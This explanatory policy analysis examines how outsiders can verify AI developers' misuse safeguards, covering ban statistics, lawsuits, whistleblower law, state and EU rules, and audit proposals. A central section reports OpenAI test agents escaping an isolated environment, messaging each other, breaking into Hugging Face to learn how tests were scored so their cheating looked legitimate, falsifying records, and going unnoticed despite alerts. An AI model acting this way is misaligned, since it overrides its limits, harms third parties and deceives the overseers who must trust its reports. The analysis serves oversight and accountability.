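
| Explanation | Accounts misusing the model | Share detected | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse doubled | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
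| Detection doubled | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Misuse halved and detection quadrupled | 500 | 80% | 400 |

In the first case, 1,600 accounts escaped detection, compared with 100 in the last, but an outsider sees 400 bans in every case.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. The figure does not show how many networks OpenAI missed, how long the disrupted ones operated before it acted, or how many returned under new accounts.

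WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had sent 75,027 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users as the year before, so reports per user rose roughly 20-fold. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to new ways of uploading images and to greater capacity for reviewing cases. Misuse may also have become more common, but the published totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

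A developer could make such figures more useful by also publishing the number of active accounts, the share of traffic it screened, the typical time from first misuse to a ban, and the share of bans it reversed on appeal. The figures would still omit misuse that the developer did not detect.

An independent source of cases can help estimate how many accounts are being misused in total. Suppose police investigations turn up 50 accounts that criminals used, and the developer had already banned 10 of them. This suggests the developer detects about 20% of misusing accounts, so if it has banned 200, there would be about 1,000 in total. The estimate assumes the police and the developer find cases independently. If both mostly catch careless criminals, the true total is higher.

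### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 became public because the victim detected it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with its production classifiers off when the agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about safeguards against human misuse, but it is very good evidence of what outsiders can learn about a failure inside a developer, and how quickly.

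| What happened | Date | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal system | 12 May | 5 August, in a talk by OpenAI | 85 days |
| Agents began breaking into Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 days |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible for the break-in | 11 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | 10 days |

OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later technical report is less flattering. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, when it found stolen credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them. OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection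 without Hugging Face's records.

The technical report also disclosed earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to another test in which agents were misusing the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI found a serious compromise of an internal system on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling that response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

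These admissions are credible because they embarrass OpenAI, but the public account of who missed which warning comes almost entirely from the company itself. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the intrusion. However, CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and companies can often keep work done for their lawyers confidential.

### What the outside investigators could see

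OpenAI also invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's August 2026 report, describes their access in unusual detail. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. As in METR's other work, the only payment was free use of the developer's models, in this case worth roughly $400,000.

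The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI supplied the data. It first chose about 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a much larger set based on a simpler search. To check whether that set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

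The records also had flaws that the investigators could not fully resolve. Agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the records, apparently as experiments. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that some had lied.

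Even so, the investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test would be scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's first statement had said that the models broke in to obtain the test's answers.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compared the 91-page outside report with OpenAI's own 37-page report. The outside report covered a narrower period. OpenAI had limited that investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the terms excluded assessment of the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation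 and planned fixes. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the team's report, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The team said that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. But the team also admitted that some of its own drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident.

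METR proposes that developers log every incident of this kind and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations or at least review them. A full log would show outsiders how many incidents a developer had chosen not to investigate.

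### What the breach means for misuse safeguards

OpenAI argues that its public products would have handled the same behaviour much better. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure, and found that the rate of attacks could fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It also ran its automatic review system on some records from the attack and found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions.

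Neither result shows how well the safeguards stop a person who wants to cause harm. OpenAI also gave no figures for false alarms or for the share of dangerous actions its review system would have caught. METR's team thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

The breach is more informative about what happens when safeguards are missing. Models with reduced safeguards broke into a real company's production systems, so someone who stole such a model, or reliably got past its safeguards, might also be able to do serious damage. The breach also showed a weakness in monitoring, because OpenAI had alerts about the agents' activity for weeks without recognising how serious the activity was. A developer could make the same mistake with alerts about a customer. To detect this weakness, an outsider would need to ask how quickly someone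 acts on an alert and who has the authority to stop the activity, as well as whether monitoring exists.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Governments can seek documents that a developer would not give an invited evaluator. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed the company in September, and his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

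The state says OpenAI admitted during the inquiry to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Like a count of banned accounts, the figure covers only the cases OpenAI noticed, and the public doesn't know how many tests the company ran or what it counted as losing control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed that each was a cyberattack.

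The complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state also claims that the true extent of the problem is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the attorney general. He said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer had identified.

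No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which could reveal when managers learned of each incident. OpenAI can ask the court to keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the case before much of the evidence becomes public. Because the suit concerns OpenAI's internal testing, even full disclosure might reveal little about the classifiers that screen customers' requests.

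A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency generally keeps the documents it collects confidential, so the public would probably learn most from a published study or a lawsuit.

State officials have also applied pressure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states and describes the model behind the attack as one OpenAI had "released". OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The difference shows that official statements need checking too, and it matters for misuse because the public could not have used an unreleased model.

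### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell outsiders where to look, but they may lose their jobs for sharing too much. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

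OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described publicly, and that it does not dismiss people for raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It did not say what information they had shared.

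The researchers dispute this account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said managers told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

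Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its models reason. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the published evidence. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could still share something without permission, and a company could use a minor breach as an excuse to remove a critic. An independent reviewer would need to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff to judge between these explanations.

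The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from outside evaluators. Its agreements with four organisations in November suggest that it hasn't pulled back completely. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may make employees more cautious when they talk to assessors, because staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe. California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

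### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

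Whether the act protects a report depends on its recipient as well as its content. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. This protection does not cover disclosures to a journalist or a private evaluator.

Suppose an engineer discovers that a biology classifier was off for a month and reasonably believes that this created a catastrophic risk. The act would protect the engineer for giving the logs to the attorney general, but not for giving them to METR without the company's permission. A separate provision of California's labour law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor. It could apply if the engineer reasonably believed that the company had illegally misled customers about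 the classifier, even if the risk was far from catastrophic.

Under these rules, the dismissed researchers' warnings to managers might count as protected reports, depending on what they said and what risk they described, but their conversations with outside evaluators probably would not. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the act requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for a legitimate reason. A court applying that test could examine the evidence that OpenAI has so far kept private.

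## Laws and pledges on disclosure and outside review

The California act that protects some whistleblowers also requires developers to publish documents about their safeguards. New York and Illinois have passed laws closely modelled on it, the European Union has more demanding rules, and six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. These laws and the accord mostly require or encourage developers to describe their safeguards and keep their own promises. None of them specifies how many harmful requests a safeguard must stop.

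### The common core of three state laws

The California act, SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same definitions. The table shows what each law requires of a large developer.

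| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Sent only to the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Same, but incidents within 72 hours |
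| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, anything another law protects | Same | Same |
| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, checks before release whether they are adequate, and uses outsiders to assess them. It must then follow the framework. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve this purpose.

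These duties require much less disclosure than the Astra card contains. A developer could probably comply without publishing a classifier's recall, its false-positive rate or the hours testers spent attacking it. It could also comply without using outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the third-party clause in all three laws as a policy commitment that the developer writes for itself rather than a duty to have an audit.

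The reporting duty extends to restricted releases. Under all three laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets any third party use the model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model offered only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, therefore needs a report.

### Misuse that the state laws leave out

The laws cover only "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

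The definition covers weapons much better than cyberattacks. It applies if a model's advice helps a terrorist build a biological weapon. But if a criminal uses a model to write ransomware and then runs the attack personally, the case probably falls outside the definition, however much damage it does, because a person is directing the attack. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 might also fall outside, because people made a few of the important decisions. A developer could therefore leave its safeguards against misuse by human hackers out of its framework and still comply.

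Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These generally have to involve death, injury or the catastrophic harm described above. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A successful jailbreak is not an incident by itself, so if a red team finds a universal jailbreak for a biology classifier and nobody uses it, the developer does not have to report it.

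The public learns little even about the incidents that qualify. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report that anonymises and combines the incidents, so readers may not be able to tell which company's safeguards failed. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Redactions and false statements

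A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and must keep the full version for five years. This is better than silent omission, but in California and New York nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. A developer could therefore withhold a classifier's overall error rates as a "trade secret" and probably face no challenge.

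All three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This may be the laws' most useful rule for safeguards. If a company says its biology classifier catches 95% of harmful requests when its own tests show 60%, the attorney general can sue. But the rule does not require companies to publish such figures.

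The fines are small for companies of this size. A single $1 million fine in California is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. A company might care more about the publicity, or about the internal documents that a lawsuit could make public.

### How New York and Illinois go further

New York's original act was broader than the amended version. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were not specific enough, and the legislature then rewrote it to match California's law.

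New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could still matter. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California's act requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including new requirements to report or publish information. For example, the office could require developers to publish error rates for their classifiers or announce important changes to them. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

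Illinois added the first audit requirement. The bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The law is otherwise generally similar to those of California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and will be the first outsider with a legal right to see the redacted text. But the developer can make the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking.

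The auditor has to state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the methods and information behind the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. The act doesn't require the developer to give the state an unredacted copy, but it protects any the state holds from public records requests.

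Outsiders could learn a great deal or almost nothing about a safeguard from an Illinois audit, depending on what the developer has promised in its framework. An auditor can check a promise of a specific level of recall against the test results and logs, but if the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor can confirm little more than that it has some and held a meeting to review them. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 were closer to the vague kind.

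The ban on misleading statements partly makes up for this, because it is in the same section of the act as the audit requirement, and the auditor has to check compliance with that whole section. The auditor therefore has a reason to check a recall figure in a system card even if the framework never mentions recall. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not have to cover it.

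### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills meant to make outside checks more trustworthy. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it in a State Senate press release as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency will set requirements for "independent verification organizations", including suitable expertise. An earlier version went further and would have created a commission to write minimum standards for compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to an analysis by the California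 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors rather than developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a 2025 version that would have set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute. The March 2026 version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have required auditors to enrol, barred conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct.

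Neither bill changes SB 53, which still lets a developer release a model without an audit. The bills may make it easier to find a competent auditor, and the register could help developers that need one to meet Illinois's requirements. Latham & Watkins expects qualified candidates to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

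### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws and gives its regulator much stronger powers. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must test it, including with adversarial tests, and must also assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

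The EU AI Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act and show how they do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter requires more from developers on safeguards than any of the state laws do. It covers large-scale cyberattacks that a model enables, whether or not a person directs them. By the time a model is released, its developer must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, which safeguards the developer relies on, and what their limits are. The report must also identify the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. The report is close to the safety case that AISI recommends.

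Under the Code, a developer should also have independent external evaluators assess its model before release. It can skip this step if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer should give independent evaluators free access for research, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Most of this information goes to the regulator rather than the public. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details if publishing them would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. European customers may therefore learn no more about a classifier than American customers, although European officials may know far more than American officials.

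Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and seek access to the model and its source code. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission sent requests for information in late August. Officials have to protect trade secrets in the replies, so the public learns less from them than the Commission does.

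### The White House accord and earlier pledges

Voluntary promises came before these laws. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their systems before release and would report publicly on the systems' capabilities and limits. The Seoul commitments of 2024 added safety frameworks and a promise to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all, so a company could comply by saying that none were.

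On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
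3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the reports from both and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The accord goes beyond the earlier pledges by including an outside check on the company's controls as well as its models. But it has no legal force, supervising agency or penalties. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, methods for their tests or duty to publish the findings. An auditor could satisfy the third layer by interviewing staff about a classifier without trying to get past it.

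The accord allows that governments may later turn its steps into law. By July 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, had already released a discussion draft of a similar proposal, the "Great American AI Act", according to DLA Piper (2026). Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. A Virginia law, SB 384, requires officials to study whether such a system is practical. An executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

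A federal law could change the state rules considerably. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents once the state has approved it. Illinois will approve a standard only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

### A classifier's threshold changes after release

Suppose a large developer releases a model with a biology classifier that blocks requests scoring above 0.6, then lowers the threshold to 0.5 a month later. The change may annoy customers, but it makes the safeguard stricter, so there is little reason for a law to require the developer to announce it.

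If students and researchers complain and the developer raises the threshold to 0.8, wrongful blocks fall sharply, but recall drops from 95% to 80%. The assistant and its name stay the same.

SB 53 requires a new public report only for a new or "substantially modified" model. The developer defines "substantially modified" in its own framework, and it might reasonably say that a classifier is a separate program, so changing it does not modify the model. The summaries the developer sends to the state every three months cover only its internal use of models. If no incident has occurred, it has no incident report to file either.

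The framework could still trigger disclosure. If it commits the developer to 95% recall, operating at 80% would breach it and could lead to a fine. The developer could avoid this by weakening the commitment, but would then have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. If the framework requires only "robust classifiers", the developer could lower recall to 80% without telling anyone. Continuing to advertise the old figure would be legally risky, though it is less clear whether leaving an old system card online would count as a misleading statement.

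| Text | Who must learn of the weaker threshold | Who else might find out |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public, if the developer has to revise its framework | The attorney general, through a whistleblower or an investigation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | The new state office, if it adopts a rule requiring notice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same, from 2028 | The annual auditor, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | A verifier or auditor the developer has chosen to hire |
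| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office, if the change undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | The Commission, by requesting documents |
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | The external auditor and the board committee |

In Illinois, if a developer changed a threshold just after one audit, the next auditor might not see the change for a year, and the developer would then have another 30 days to publish the report. An auditor who looked only at the current threshold could miss a change that the developer had since reversed, so the audit would need to include the change history.

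The EU's Code comes closest to requiring prompt notice. A developer that signs it must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, and a drop from 95% to 80% could well qualify. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before the change reaches customers. But the developer is the first to judge whether the change matters, and it might argue that this deadline doesn't apply to a separate classifier. Even if it informed the AI Office, customers might never hear about the change.

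This example also shows that the state laws give developers a bad incentive to make vague promises, because they are much more likely to be fined for breaking precise ones. New York's "in detail" requirement could reduce this problem if the state enforces it. A more direct solution would be to require developers to include a measurable standard for each main safeguard in every framework and give notice whenever performance falls below it.

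### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach behind SB 53. It argues that rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while rules written too late may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because developers have much of the technical knowledge needed to manage the risks, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. Policymakers can then use the resulting evidence to write stricter or better-aimed rules.

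The argument is especially persuasive for misuse safeguards. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers within about a year, and a law requiring the original design would have hindered that change. There is also no agreed figure for how much recall is enough. A law that makes developers state their own standards could help regulators learn which standards are achievable.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't claim that SB 53 is sufficient. They want California to strengthen the network of organisations that evaluate AI and to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also consider the level of detail in safety frameworks one of the state's most important early choices. Several contributors have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome, which doesn't weaken the reasoning but is something readers should know. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers,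 is now at Anthropic; Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI; and Michael Chen, another writer, has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

People who want stricter duties object that the laws rely much more on trust than on verification. The law firm Akerman argues that neither California nor New York has a clear way to confirm that a developer follows its own framework, and that such rules leave the public to judge the disclosures itself. The text of SB 53 largely supports this criticism, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a classifier, demand its logs or order a test. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but usually needs some reason for suspicion first. Even then, California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests that getting the evidence can be slow.

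This objection is serious because the law is supposed to produce evidence to guide later policy, and it won't if developers publish vague frameworks that nobody checks. Illinois's audits are a substantial improvement, but they can't fix a framework that contains no measurable commitments.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the White House accord to detailed regulation because companies can adapt their controls quickly and choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license them. It warns that rules imposed in advance tend to become too prescriptive and hold back innovation. It thinks the accord could still be enforced, since the Federal Trade Commission might penalise a company that broke a public promise.

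Cato also criticises the accord for leaving the government's powers undefined. Nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or what penalties the government could impose. Companies that didn't sign have no clear duties, and smaller ones had no say in rules that courts might later treat as an industry standard. Cato fears that officials could use this uncertainty to punish companies they dislike.

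The flexibility Cato praises is valuable, but Cato goes too far in claiming that audits under the accord would assure the public of the "highest standards of care". A company can choose a lenient auditor, set a narrow scope and keep the report private. The Federal Trade Commission would also have trouble showing that a company had broken a promise as loose as having "robust" controls. A law could address both problems and still leave the design of safeguards to developers. It could require them to state measurable standards, record every change that affects those standards, and let an independent auditor see the records.

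## Proposals for independent audit of safeguards

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, sets out the most developed plan for giving auditors access to such records. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to check a developer's claims and judge its practice against a standard. The plan covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best available, and mainly those that keep their model weights private.

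The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that no donor provides most of the group's funding and that it doesn't mainly intend to conduct audits itself. Several co-authors work at organisations that probably would carry out audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical problems well, but they also stand to gain if audits become common.

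### Eight principles

The plan rests on eight principles:

- Auditors cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.
- They judge the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as particular models.
- Each audit states how much confidence its findings deserve.
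- Auditors see enough to reach a sound conclusion, under controls that protect the company's secrets.
- Monitoring continues between audits, and a finding lapses when its assumptions stop being true.
- Auditors are experts with no financial stake in the result.
- They follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and they record enough for another auditor to repeat the work.
- Reports state the scope, conclusions and reasoning, and the public gets at least a summary.

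Judging the whole company is especially important for misuse safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company and draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. An auditor might test the classifier on a company's main product and miss a version for business partners that runs without it. The company might change the classifier's settings after the test. A classifier that works well on individual conversations might still miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. And someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without the classifier.

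### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how sure an auditor can be of a finding, not how well the safeguard works. For example, an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a classifier works very poorly.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
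| Access to systems | Several versions of the model through an API, with classifiers on or off | All safeguards, and samples of training and testing logs | All models, training data and detailed logs | Same, plus tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware |
| Access to the company | Written statements, some documents and key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee | Same, plus inspections at short notice |
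| What the auditor still assumes | The company's statements are mostly true | The parts examined are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

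Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates are highly uncertain. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all developers of frontier models. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first examples. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to become practical by mid-2026. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would meet AAL-2's minimum length, but its assessment covers a much smaller part of the company than AAL-2 requires.

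AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers, governments and donors soon invest heavily in the necessary tools.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its classifier catches 95% of weapons-related requests. Before starting, an auditor at any level would need to know which weapons and products the claim covers and how many harmless requests the classifier also blocks.

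At AAL-1, the auditor might spend three weeks writing 400 harmful requests and sending them through the API. If the classifier blocks 380 of them, its measured recall is 95%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The auditor can then switch the classifier off to see how many of the requests the model refuses by itself, and can try a limited number of jailbreaks. But the auditor can't verify that customers get the same classifier or see how the company calculated its own recall figure.

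At AAL-2, the auditor has several months and repeats a sample of the company's tests. If the company tested the classifier on five sets of requests and published only the best result, the auditor might find the other four in the testing logs. Interviews can show whether staff followed the written procedure for releasing the classifier. The auditor also compares statistical signatures of the audited model with those of the model customers use, and attacks the safeguards much more thoroughly. The main remaining weakness is that the auditor sees only samples. If one of the company's ten products lacks the classifier and the auditor picks three products at random, the chance of missing that product is 70%.

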